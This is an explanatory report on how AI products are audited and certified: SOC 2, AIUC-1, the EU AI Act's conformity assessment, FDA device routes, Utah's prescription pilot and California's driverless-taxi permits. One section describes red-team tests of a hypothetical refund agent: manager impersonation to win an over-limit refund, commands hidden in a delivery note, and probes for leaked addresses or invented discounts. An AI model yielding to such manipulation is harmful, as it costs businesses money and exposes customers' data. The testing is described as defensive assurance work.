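In a SOC 2 audit of an AI company, the accountant might check whether former employees can still read customers' conversations, or whether someone approved the latest software change. The accountant would not normally try to trick an agent into paying out money. Zeltser notes that SOC 2 does not cover such risks.

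This may change somewhat. The AICPA has published a draft of new SOC 2 criteria and is taking comments until January 15, 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). KPMG says in a webcast notice that the changes are expected to cover emerging technologies such as AI. That could still mean better records about AI but no testing of how it behaves.

On October 19, 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering. Desai, whose firm audits against AIUC-1, describes it as a SOC 2 examination paired with AIUC-1 certification, including quarterly retesting. The two complement each other because the accountant checks who can enter and change the system, while AIUC tests what the agent does. The partners call the offering the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents, according to *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*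 (Bramwell, 2026). "Comprehensive" is the partners' own description, and business risk doesn't include everything that could go wrong with a model. A buyer should also check that both documents cover the same product, since a supplier could have a SOC 2 report on its main platform and an AIUC-1 certificate for one agent.

### Other product schemes

HITRUST, an American organization best known for certifying security in health care, introduced an AI security certification in late 2024. The certification adds as many as 44 controls to an ordinary HITRUST assessment and covers threats such as tampering with a model or its data. It does not cover whether the AI gives good answers.

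IEEE's CertifAIEd program assesses AI products for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. South Korea's Telecommunications Technology Association introduced a certificate for trustworthy AI in 2023. Both cover more of the ethical questions than HITRUST does.

Singapore's AI Verify, launched in 2022, is a testing framework with free software that companies can use on their own products. Companies that use it do not receive a certificate. In a 2025 pilot, Singapore matched 17 organizations that used AI with 16 specialist testing firms, then set up a permanent "sandbox" for similar tests. Customers have to ask the company for the results of such a test.

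The Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI accepts both self-assessments and outside certificates, so readers need to check which kind an entry is based on.

| Scheme and issuer | What it examines | Criteria | Testing or paperwork | Validity | Known holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1, from AIUC | A particular agent | 51 requirements in six areas | Both | One year, with tests at least quarterly | At least seven |
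| SOC 2, from an accounting firm | Controls over an information system | AICPA's Trust Services Criteria | Mostly records, interviews and samples | Covers a past date or period | OpenAI and many other companies; no complete public list |
| STAR for AI, from the Cloud Security Alliance | A provider of AI or cloud services | The Alliance's own controls, or an outside standard | Mostly paperwork, unless the entry rests on AIUC-1 | Depends on the assessment behind the entry | Anthropic, among others |
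| AI Verify, from Singapore | An AI product | A government testing framework | Both, usually by the company itself | None | None, because it issues no certificate |

### A customer-service agent on test

Suppose a company called Larkfield sells an agent to online shops. The agent answers customers, looks up their orders and gives refunds of up to $100. It runs on a general-purpose model that Larkfield rents from a frontier developer. *AIUC-1 Certification*, a glossary page from Fin, which sells a certified agent of this kind, points out that such agents may read customer data and trigger other processes, so they can do more damage than a chatbot that only talks.

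A tester poses as a customer and asks for a $400 refund. When the agent refuses, the tester claims to be the shop's manager. The agent fails the test if it then issues the refund.

AIUC uses a similar case to show how its controls work together. The auditor looks for settings that restrict which tools the agent can use (control D003.1), limits on transactions (D003.2) and a log of the agent's tool use (D003.3). Separately, a tester tries to make the agent take unauthorized actions (D004.1). Larkfield could set the $100 limit in the model's written instructions or in the payment system. A customer may get the model to ignore its instructions, but a limit in the payment system would block a $400 refund whatever the model does.

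The tests should also catch other common failures. A tester can hide a command in a delivery note, ask for another customer's address, or ask about a discount that doesn't exist to see whether the agent invents the terms. Larkfield can also choose a risk for AIUC to test for, such as the agent refusing valid refunds more often when customers write poor English.

Rare failures are harder to catch. Suppose Larkfield's agent passes all 900 of its tests. A standard rule of thumb is that, with 95% confidence, the failure rate is at most about 3 divided by the number of tests, which here is one in 300. If the agent handles 30,000 conversations a month, up to about 100 could still go wrong. The rule also requires the tests to be a random sample of real conversations, which they are not. Testers try harder than most customers to cause trouble, but they can't think of everything customers might type.

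### When the model is updated

AIUC tests Larkfield's agent in January. In February, Larkfield switches the agent to a newer version of its model, but AIUC doesn't test again until April. For about two months, shops could be using a certified agent running on a model version that AIUC hasn't tested in that agent.

AIUC-1 has controls on testing before deployment and on approving changes, including changes of model, so Larkfield should have done its own tests in February, but those are first-party tests. AIUC also recommends that banks reassess an AI system when the model, its version or its safety settings change, but this advice is about the banks' own reviews. A buyer should therefore ask Larkfield whether a new model leads to new AIUC tests immediately or only at the next quarterly round.

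AIUC prefers to retest only what a change affects, if the company can show that the rest is unaffected. This is easy to show for the payment system's $100 limit, which doesn't depend on the model. It is much harder to show for the agent's resistance to hidden commands or its tendency to invent discounts, because a new model may behave differently in any conversation. A more capable model may also use its tools in ways the old one didn't.

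Quarterly testing is still a clear improvement on the yearly visits under ISO/IEC 42001. A buyer can narrow the remaining gap by contract. Larkfield could agree to stay on a fixed version of the model while the developer offers it, and to give notice and rerun the main tests before switching. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results as well as the certificate.

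### Why the result does not cover the model

AIUC tests the model only as part of Larkfield's agent. If the agent refuses to write malicious software, that may be because a filter blocks everything unrelated to shopping, and the same model might comply in a product without that filter. If the agent reveals a stranger's address, the cause may be that Larkfield gave it access to too many records, rather than a fault in the model.

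Most of the tests concern harm to the company that uses the agent or to its customers, such as wrong refunds and leaked data. AIUC-1 does have controls against cyberattacks and catastrophic misuse, but *What is AIUC-1*, a guide by the consultancy CompliancePoint, says they require companies to "implement or document" guardrails. Zeltser also warns that documents alone can satisfy some of the safety and society controls, and advises buyers to check what was tested for those controls. Finding out whether a frontier model could help someone build a biological weapon requires different tests and usually much more access to the model.

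## Passing the European Union's assessment for high-risk AI

ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 are voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to undergo a conformity assessment before they can be sold. The provider is responsible for the assessment. This is the company that develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. A provider that skips the assessment risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, and authorities can order the product off the market. For most of the sensitive uses that the Act lists, however, the provider carries out the assessment itself.

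The EU's rules for high-risk AI do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU moved their start to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2, 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

### Which systems are high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses of AI, such as hiring, education, law enforcement and biometric identification. A system intended for one of these uses is normally high-risk. Annex III covers Pellworth's applicant-ranking software because the software is intended for hiring.

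Some tools for these uses are not classed as high-risk. Article 6 sets the conditions, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current text, reproduces them. One condition is that the tool performs only "a narrow procedural task", which might describe software that converts CVs to a common layout. Before selling such a tool, the provider must still document why it is not high-risk and register the tool in an EU database. But a tool that profiles people, meaning it automatically evaluates them using their personal data, is always high-risk. Ranking applicants is profiling, so Pellworth can't use this exception.

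An AI system is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that must be independently assessed before sale under one of the EU laws listed in Annex I. These laws cover products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. The 2026 amendment narrowed the meaning of "safety component" to exclude software that only makes a product more convenient or efficient, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

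Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, argue that this reliance on product law neglects risks specific to AI. An AI component can fall outside the high-risk rules just because lawmakers saw no need for an independent check on the product that contains it, perhaps long before anyone thought of adding AI. They work for Germany's accreditation body, which has a professional interest in independent assessment, but the gap they describe follows directly from the wording of Article 6.

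### The technical file and the quality management system

Pellworth must next prepare the technical file, which covers the software's intended purpose, its design, the data it relies on, the tests and their results, and the arrangements for human oversight. Pellworth must complete the file before the first sale and keep it for ten years. As a small company, it may use a simplified form. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendment extends this option to larger firms with fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover or assets.

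The file must show that the software meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 9, Pellworth must identify the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in both normal use and foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until it judges the remaining risk acceptable. It must also test the software before sale, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance. Under Article 10, its data must be relevant and "sufficiently representative" of the people the software will rank. If Pellworth trained its software on applications from German engineers and wants to sell it to French hospitals, it probably needs more data. Other articles cover logging, instructions for users, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

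Like ISO/IEC 42001, these requirements set no numerical pass mark, so Pellworth and a competitor could again choose different limits. But the requirements apply to the software itself as well as to how Pellworth manages it, and a regulator can later reject Pellworth's judgment of what risk is acceptable.

Article 17 also requires Pellworth to have a quality management system. The company must have written procedures for designing and testing the software, handling data, managing risk and reporting incidents, and name the people responsible.

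### Who carries out the assessment

Article 43 determines whether the provider may assess its own system or must go to a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a member state.

| Type of system | Who assesses it | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Most Annex III uses, including hiring, education and law enforcement | The provider | Internal control (Annex VI) |
| Biometric systems in Annex III, if the provider fully applies harmonized standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | Annex VI or Annex VII |
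| Biometric systems in Annex III, if those standards are missing or the provider applies them only in part | A notified body | Annex VII |
| High-risk AI in products under Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the product law requires | The existing product procedure, with the AI Act's requirements added |
| AI in products under Section B of Annex I, such as vehicles | Nobody under the AI Act | The sector's own rules |

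Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself when suitable standards are missing.

Bundesnetzagentur's *Notification*, a page from Germany's main AI regulator, wrongly states that every high-risk system has to go through a notified body. Under Article 43(2), hiring software goes through internal control, without a notified body.

The EU wanted to avoid assessing regulated products twice, so a lift maker follows the usual procedure for lifts, and the assessor checks the AI Act's requirements at the same time. Jacobs and colleagues question whether procedures written for other products are suitable for assessing AI. Fewer products will be assessed this way because the amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B. AI in machines will instead come under machinery law, which is supposed to provide equivalent protection. By August 2, 2027, the Commission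 must also specify where other product laws already protect people well enough to limit particular duties under the AI Act.

### A CV-screening tool, from self-assessment to monitoring

Pellworth follows the three parts of Annex VI. It verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, examines its technical file to see whether the software meets the requirements, and checks that its development process and monitoring plans match the file. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has published a guide to the assessment procedure as part of its sandbox, a program in which companies try out the rules under supervision.

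Pellworth then signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it formally responsible for the claim that its software complies, and adds the CE marking. This is the same mark that appears on toys and kettles, though for software it can be digital. Pellworth doesn't need anyone's permission to use it. The mark is followed by an identification number only if a notified body carried out the assessment under the AI Act, so a buyer should expect a hiring tool's CE marking to have no number. The buyer can ask for the declaration, which identifies the system and the standards that the provider applied.

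Before the first sale, Pellworth also registers itself and its software in the EU database. No official has to approve the entry. Most entries are public, but those for law enforcement and migration are in a restricted section. The amendment also reduces the information providers must supply, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

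After the sale, Pellworth must collect and review information on how the software performs, and report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days. Serious incidents include deaths, injuries and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. If an employer discovers that the software has been unlawfully rejecting older applicants, Pellworth may have to report this.

Nobody outside Pellworth has to look at the software before employers start using it. A national authority can demand the file later, for example after a complaint, but at first the CE marking rests only on Pellworth's own declaration. A false declaration can lead to a fine, so the marking carries more risk for Pellworth than a claim in a brochure.

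### A face-recognition system

Harrowby, another invented company, sells a system that compares the faces of people entering a stadium with photographs of banned fans. This is remote biometric identification, because it identifies people from a database without their active involvement. A phone that checks whether its owner is holding it is not high-risk, because it only verifies one claimed identity. Even if Harrowby's system passes the assessment, data protection law may forbid a stadium to use it, and the Act itself prohibits most live use by police in public places.

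Some of the harmonized standards Harrowby would need don't exist, so it can't choose internal control and must apply to a notified body under Annex VII. The body's assessors audit its quality management system and examine the technical file. They can see the training and testing data where they need to, and can ask for more evidence or further tests. If Harrowby's own tests don't satisfy them, they must carry out adequate tests themselves. As a last resort, they can demand access to the trained model, including its parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. This is far more access than an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would normally expect.

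Suppose Harrowby proposes a threshold of one false match for every 10,000 people checked. With 40,000 spectators, about four innocent people would be flagged at each game. The Act sets no maximum rate of false matches, so the notified body must judge whether Harrowby's threshold is suitable for a stadium. The Act normally requires at least two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, which gives those four spectators some protection.

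If the system passes, Harrowby receives a certificate valid for up to four years, and the notified body audits Harrowby periodically. Harrowby must also get the notified body's approval for changes that could affect compliance. If the system fails because of its training data, Harrowby has to retrain it before applying again.

A public supervisor replaces the notified body when the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities. In other cases, the notified body is usually a private firm hired by the provider, and Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticized the Act for this. Voluntary certificates involve the same conflict of interest, but under the Act a public authority must designate the notified body and monitor its work.

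### Harmonized standards and the presumption of conformity

A harmonized standard brings a presumption of conformity. This is only a convenience for Pellworth, which could show in other ways that its data and tests are good enough. A full set of standards would also let Harrowby use self-assessment.

So far there is one harmonised standard, EN 18286, which covers quality management. EVS, the Estonian standards body, explains that it helps providers comply with Article 17. It does not create a presumption that hiring software is accurate or that its data are representative. Providers should also check the standard's reference in the Official Journal, because its legal effect depends on that reference and commercial catalogues can be out of date. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry from before publication, still lists EN 18286 as "Not Harmonized".

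The remaining standards are late. The Commission asked for them in May 2023, and European Parliament Research reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In October 2026, all except EN 18286 were still in development. CEN-CENELEC sent its draft on risk management, *AI Risk Management* (2026), to national members for comment only in May. According to a fact sheet on Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, the responsible committee has published 18 standards and has 35 in development. The 18 include technical reports and a standard on the skills of AI ethicists, none of which create a presumption of conformity.

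To save time, the standards bodies decided in October 2025 that a draft could skip the final vote if national members supported it at the comment stage. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this "exceptional and temporary" and says that comments on such drafts would be held for the next version. The first edition of a standard may therefore contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

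An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate creates no presumption of conformity, because the Commission has not cited that standard in the Official Journal. ISO/IEC 42001 also serves an organization's own objectives, while CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes EN 18286 as meant to help providers meet "applicable regulatory requirements". Pellworth can reuse much of its ISO/IEC 42001 paperwork, such as its risk records and audit procedures, but it still has to show separately that it meets Article 17 and that its software meets the product requirements.

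### How many notified bodies there are

The number of notified bodies designated under the AI Act is probably zero or close to it, although there seems to be no official total to confirm this. Article 35, reproduced in DATUREX's *Identification numbers and lists of notified bodies*, requires the Commission to keep a public list with each body's identification number and the activities it may assess. Anyone hiring an assessor should check that list, since a firm may be a notified body for radio equipment, for instance, but not for AI.

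The best evidence comes from Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, which wrote in May 2026 that designation could begin only after the EU and the member states had adopted implementing acts, perhaps in early 2027. Its members want to do this work, so they have a reason to press for speed, but they are also well placed to know whether they can apply.

Governments have been slow too. The rules on designating assessors have applied since August 2, 2025, which was also the deadline for member states to name their AI authorities. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that some had not formally done so a week before the deadline. Germany's implementing law came into force almost a year late, on July 29, 2026, according to Bundesnetzagentur (2026). When the Commission proposed the amendment, it still planned to write guidelines on the competence and designation of assessors,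 according to the proposal on IPEX, an information exchange for EU parliaments.

Harrowby therefore can't assess itself without the missing standards, and it may not find a notified body to assess it. It can still sell its system today, and a system on the market before December 2, 2027 can stay there unchanged. But if nothing improves by then, Harrowby won't be able to launch a new system or substantially modify the old one.

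### The delay and the objections to it

The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, and those for AI in products a year later. On June 16, 2026, the European Parliament voted 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to postpone both sets of rules. The new law appeared in the Official Journal on July 24, nine days before the first deadline. It delays the rules by 16 months for Annex III systems and 12 months for AI in products.

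The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explain that standards, national authorities and arrangements for assessment were all late, which made compliance a heavier burden than lawmakers had expected. The amendment also requires the Commission to request standards that cover both the AI Act and existing product law, so that manufacturers don't have to follow two sets.

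In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive and the changes "more cosmetic than real". Raposo thinks they only give the EU more time. Team-NB, by contrast, complains that the extra time for products is too short, because lawmakers had already let almost two years pass "largely unused". It expects bottlenecks near the deadline and more complicated assessments as long as standards are missing. In October 2025 it had already warned that a shortage of assessors could "massively hinder" the regulation of AI (Taylor, 2025, *Euro Roundup*).

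There was a strong case for some delay, since it makes little sense to require an assessment that nobody can carry out, but Pellworth could have assessed its own software in 2026, with more work and less legal certainty. The delay leaves job applicants without these protections for another 16 months, and some will wait longer because systems already on the market on December 2, 2027 are exempt until their providers substantially modify them. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if unmodified. A buyer in 2028 should therefore ask when a product first went on sale, since an older one may lawfully have no CE marking under the Act.

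### When a general-purpose model is inside

Pellworth may well build its software on a general-purpose model rented from a frontier developer. Pellworth is then the provider of the high-risk system and has to complete the assessment. The developer has separate duties as the model's provider, but the model does not need a CE marking.

This makes Pellworth answerable for a component it did not make and can't fully inspect. Article 25 requires a written agreement in which the supplier promises the information and technical access Pellworth needs to comply. Even so, Pellworth is unlikely to see all of the model's training data, and will have to rely on the developer's documents and on tests it runs itself on the rankings. Those tests concern recruitment and would not normally cover whether the model can help someone build a biological weapon, so the CE marking on a hiring tool does not show whether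 the model poses that danger.

Responsibility can also pass to a customer. An employer that sets up a general chatbot to rank applicants changes its intended purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system, so the employer must write a technical file and complete an assessment. The chatbot's developer doesn't have to hand over the documentation if it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. But the developer can't rely on a disclaimer if its sales staff promote the chatbot to recruiters, because the legal definition of intended purpose covers uses described in "promotional or sales materials".

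A frontier developer that sells a hiring tool built on its own model is the provider of both, so the Commission's AI Office supervises the tool instead of the national authorities, with exceptions for some sectors. The same applies if two companies in one group make the model and the tool. According to Orrick, the AI Office will also be responsible for the conformity assessments of such systems, again with exceptions. This probably changes little before a hiring tool is sold, since the tool needs no outside assessment. The developer of a face-recognition system, however, might deal with the AI Office instead of choosing a notified body.

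Changing the model requires a new assessment if the change is a "substantial modification", meaning one that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Pellworth can plan for routine updates by describing them in its file, along with the tests that each new version must pass. If it switches to another developer's model without such a plan, and the rankings become less accurate or less fair, it must reassess the software before selling the new version.

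## Getting approval for AI in medicine and in vehicles

The maker of an insulin app or a driverless taxi usually has to wait for permission from a government agency, which can later withdraw it. By contrast, a company can put the CE marking on a hiring tool without any official having looked at the software.

### The FDA's three routes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) divides medical devices, including software, into three classes by risk. The class largely determines how much the maker must show before selling the device, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains.

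| Route | Devices | What the maker must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Mostly moderate risk (Class II) | The device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market |
| De Novo | Low or moderate risk, but new in kind | The device is safe and effective for its purpose, although there is no older device to compare it with |
| Premarket approval | High risk (Class III) | Clinical evidence supports the device's safety and effectiveness |

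The FDA "clears" a device under 510(k) and "approves" one under premarket approval. Clearance is based on a comparison with an older device, and a company that presents clearance as official approval breaks the FDA's rules.

UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin, took the 510(k) route. A doctor sets each patient's starting dose, maximum dose and rules for changing it. The patient reports blood sugar readings by typing or talking, and the app responds with the next dose. The company compared its app with d-Nav, an older insulin calculator that has the same intended use. The differences included UpDoc's voice and chat functions and a safety lock. If a patient reports a symptom that the doctor's plan doesn't cover, UpDoc stops giving doses and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

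According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the company submitted software tests and studies of whether patients and doctors could use the app safely, but no clinical study. The FDA cleared the app on December 23, less than three months after receiving the application (FDA, 2025).

### How many devices, and whether any uses a language model

The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, according to *FDA AI-Enabled Medical Device Authorization Pathways* (Laurent, 2026). The agency cautions that the list is not comprehensive. About three quarters of the devices are for radiology (IntuitionLabs, *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List*, 2026). When the list had 1,247 entries, 1,195 of them (96%) had come through 510(k), the easiest of the three routes, according to *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*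 (FDA Law Blog).

Sources disagree on whether any of these devices uses a large language model. The Congressional Research Service wrote on June 10, 2026, that the FDA did not appear to have authorized any device with generative AI, and The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) found none on the September list. But on June 25, UpDoc announced that its cleared software uses language models to talk to patients. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) points out that the FDA's public documents describe the software's voice and chat functions without naming a model.

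The answer is therefore probably one, based on the company's own statement. Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* says that even in UpDoc, the language model only handles the conversation, while fixed rules calculate the dose. The model shouldn't be able to invent a dose, but it could mishear "90" as "190" and pass the wrong reading to the dose calculator.

### Clinical evidence and recalls

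FDA authorization does not show that an AI device improves patients' health. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched trial registers and medical literature for every AI device the FDA had authorized by December 5, 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices were linked to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time. Three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths, illness or return visits to the hospital.

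The search could have missed trials registered under another name. Many makers test their software on stored scans. These tests can show that a tool finds tumors, but not that it helps patients live longer.

Recalls are another indication of quality. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by November 2024. It linked 60 of them, about 6%, to 182 recalls, and roughly 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization. A recall may require only a software update, so the recalled devices weren't necessarily dangerous. But many faults appeared soon after the FDA's review, which suggests that more testing beforehand would have caught some of them.

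### Why a chatbot can answer health questions without approval

The FDA has authority only over software that meets the legal definition of a device. Whether software qualifies depends mainly on its intended use, which regulators infer from the maker's labels, advertising and other claims. Federal law excludes software for administering hospitals, keeping patient records or encouraging a healthy lifestyle. It also excludes some tools that advise health professionals, if the professionals can independently review the reasons for the advice.

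Developers typically offer general chatbots for tasks such as writing, coding and research. A chatbot can fall outside medical device law if its developer doesn't promote it for diagnosing or treating disease, even if millions of people ask it about chest pain. But a company that puts the same model into an app and advertises the app for adjusting insulin is selling a medical device. The general chatbot might also discuss insulin doses, but the FDA would not have reviewed its answers.

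A maker that states a narrow medical purpose gets more scrutiny than one that states none. This uncomfortable result follows from what the FDA regulates. The agency says it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices" (quoted in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, 2026).

A disclaimer doesn't always help a software maker avoid regulation. In a discussion paper from August 2026, the FDA reasons that software that tells someone how to change their insulin dose is still giving an instruction, even if it adds "talk to your doctor". The exclusion for software that advises health professionals doesn't cover apps for patients.

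### Agreeing on changes in advance

A device maker normally has to submit a new application to the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. This rule suits hardware such as hip implants better than software that is updated every month. Since 2022, the law has therefore allowed a "predetermined change control plan", in which the maker describes future changes and how it will test them. Once the FDA agrees to the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application.

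UpDoc's plan covers six categories of change. The company may, for example, raise the highest dose that doctors can set, add Spanish or accept readings from a new glucose monitor. Each update must pass every software test, and the dose calculation must remain deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same dose.

None of the six categories mentions replacing the language model. If a new model could significantly affect safety, UpDoc would need a new clearance, and selling the changed app without one would be illegal. But the company is the first to judge whether the effect is significant.

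The plan may also be of little use if the model's developer changes the model without telling the device maker. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA has asked how makers should detect such changes. A hospital can ask whether the device maker's contract with the developer covers them.

### Examining AI like a doctor

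In an August 2026 paper, the FDA asks whether it should assess generative AI somewhat as doctors are assessed (the paper is described on the agency's page *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*). A new doctor passes exams, works under supervision and undergoes further checks later, rather than being tested on every possible patient.

An AI device would first go through standardized tests. Some would check whether it recognizes emergencies, keeps to its job when users try to manipulate it, and works for people with different accents. Sending everyone to the emergency room would count as a failure. The maker might then run the device on past cases, run it silently alongside doctors, have actors play patients, or conduct a full clinical study. The FDA would ask for more evidence the more independently the device acts and the more harm a wrong answer could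 do. Advice on hydrocortisone for poison ivy would need less evidence than advice on whether chest pain requires going to the hospital.

The tests would apply to the finished device, "not the foundation model standing alone". A model's developer could file confidential information with the FDA for device makers to use in their applications. However, Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the filing would not authorize the model for any medical use.

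The most contested idea is to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterward. Innolitics, which helps companies through FDA review, supports this trade because monitoring can reveal failures that earlier studies would not predict, and because the trade saves companies money. Lenz (2026) observes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA has suggested it before but has been reluctant to make it. The main objection is that patients are exposed to the failures that monitoring reveals, so the FDA would have to notice problems and act on them quickly.

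The paper is not policy. RAPS's *Stakeholders offer competing views on FDA's regulatory approach* counted more than 500 comments, and the agency has yet to respond to them. A pilot program called TEMPO already works partly this way. For selected devices that treat certain chronic diseases, the FDA intends not to enforce the requirement for authorization before sale while the makers collect data on how patients do. The first participant, announced in July 2026, was a glucose program from Dexcom. In *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026), the FDA states that it has not yet evaluated whether the pilot's devices are effective for these uses. Being "selected by the FDA" is therefore not the same as being cleared. Nor is a "breakthrough" designation, which can speed up the FDA's review but doesn't permit a company to sell the device.

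### Letting AI do licensed work

The FDA decides whether a product may be sold, while the states decide who may practice medicine. Utah has let an AI agent do a small part of a doctor's job. Doctronic's software renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes, high blood pressure and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Physicians review its decisions for the first 250 patients, and some cases go to a human.

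Utah's AI office signed a "regulatory mitigation agreement" with Doctronic that relaxes state rules for that company alone, under agreed conditions. Doctronic's software does not hold a medical license, and the agreement can't exempt it from federal law if its functions make it a medical device. *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, by lawyers at Quarles, asks whether the legal definition of a "prescriber" can include AI and whether a pharmacy in another state could accept such a prescription.

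The review of 250 patients is a useful safeguard, but it would miss rare mistakes. Even if the physicians found none, the rule of thumb for error rates would put the true rate at up to 3 in 250, or 12 in 1,000 patients. Without the patient's existing records from an in-person provider, the software might also lack information about a recent test result or a drug that the patient forgot to mention. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the pilot should require access to those records.

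The state also promotes the project it supervises. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* promises that the AI office will "rigorously evaluate" the software. An evaluation by someone outside the partnership would be more convincing.

Other states have restricted AI therapy instead. In August 2025, Illinois barred companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists in Illinois may still use AI for tasks such as scheduling and, with the client's consent, for notes. Nevada had already banned companies from presenting an AI system as able to provide mental health care. These laws also depend heavily on what a company says it is offering, so they may not cover a general chatbot that someone uses as a therapist.

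### Accrediting the hospital

In American health care, "accreditation" usually means that a private body has inspected a hospital or other provider and found that it meets a standard. In ISO standards, the term applies instead to the assessor.

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits many American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published guidance on the responsible use of AI. Under the guidance, hospitals should put someone in charge of AI, protect patients' data, check tools for bias, monitor them in use, train staff and report safety problems. The guidance is voluntary, and the two organizations planned to base a voluntary certification on it. URAC, another accreditor, introduced a health care AI program the same month, with separate tracks for organizations that use AI and those that develop it.

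A hospital with such a credential might use a tool that looks for strokes on brain scans. The assessor may have checked that the hospital compares the tool's results with its radiologists' findings and can switch the tool off. But the assessor has not determined how many strokes the tool misses, and another hospital could use the same tool without monitoring it. Even the track for developers covers an organization rather than a tool, much as an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does.

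This is still worth having, because a good tool can fail in a badly run hospital. For instance, a tool's accuracy might drop after the hospital buys a new scanner, and only the hospital's own monitoring would show the drop. A patient or insurer would want both the FDA's authorization for the tool and evidence that the hospital uses it properly.

### A driverless taxi in California

California does not issue a single license for driverless taxis. A company needs permits from two agencies, and gets them in stages:

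1. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) permits the company to test its cars on public roads with a trained safety driver. The company must have $5 million in insurance or an equivalent, and must report collisions.
2. A second DMV permit allows testing with nobody at the wheel. The company needs a remote link to the car and a plan that tells police and firefighters how to deal with it.
3. A DMV deployment permit allows use by the public. The company must state the roads, speeds and weather in which the car can drive itself, and certify that it won't do so outside those limits.
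4. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates taxi-like services, separately decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them.

In 2025 the DMV proposed setting a minimum number of test miles for each stage, so an applicant should check the current regulations. A company may need further approval to drive in new areas or at higher speeds.

The DMV can suspend permits, as it did with Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. In August 2023 the Commission allowed Cruise to run a paid driverless service in San Francisco at all hours. On October 2, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment, effective immediately. It found that the cars were not safe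 for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise could continue testing in California only with safety drivers. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business.

The permits let the DMV take the driverless cars off the road without first winning a lawsuit, though they did not prevent the accident. The DMV also had to depend partly on what Cruise told it. The DMV said Cruise did not at first show it the video of the dragging, but Cruise disputed this.

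### Type approval

Europe regulates vehicles through type approval, in which a national authority approves a model of car before the maker sells it. A technical service tests sample vehicles and, for automated driving, also examines how the maker manages safety. If the model passes, the maker can sell it throughout the EU, and every car must match the approved type. The authority can withdraw approval if the cars turn out to be dangerous.

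The United States has no equivalent. Carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can order a recall if it finds a defect. California partly fills this gap by using permits to control which companies may operate driverless cars and where.

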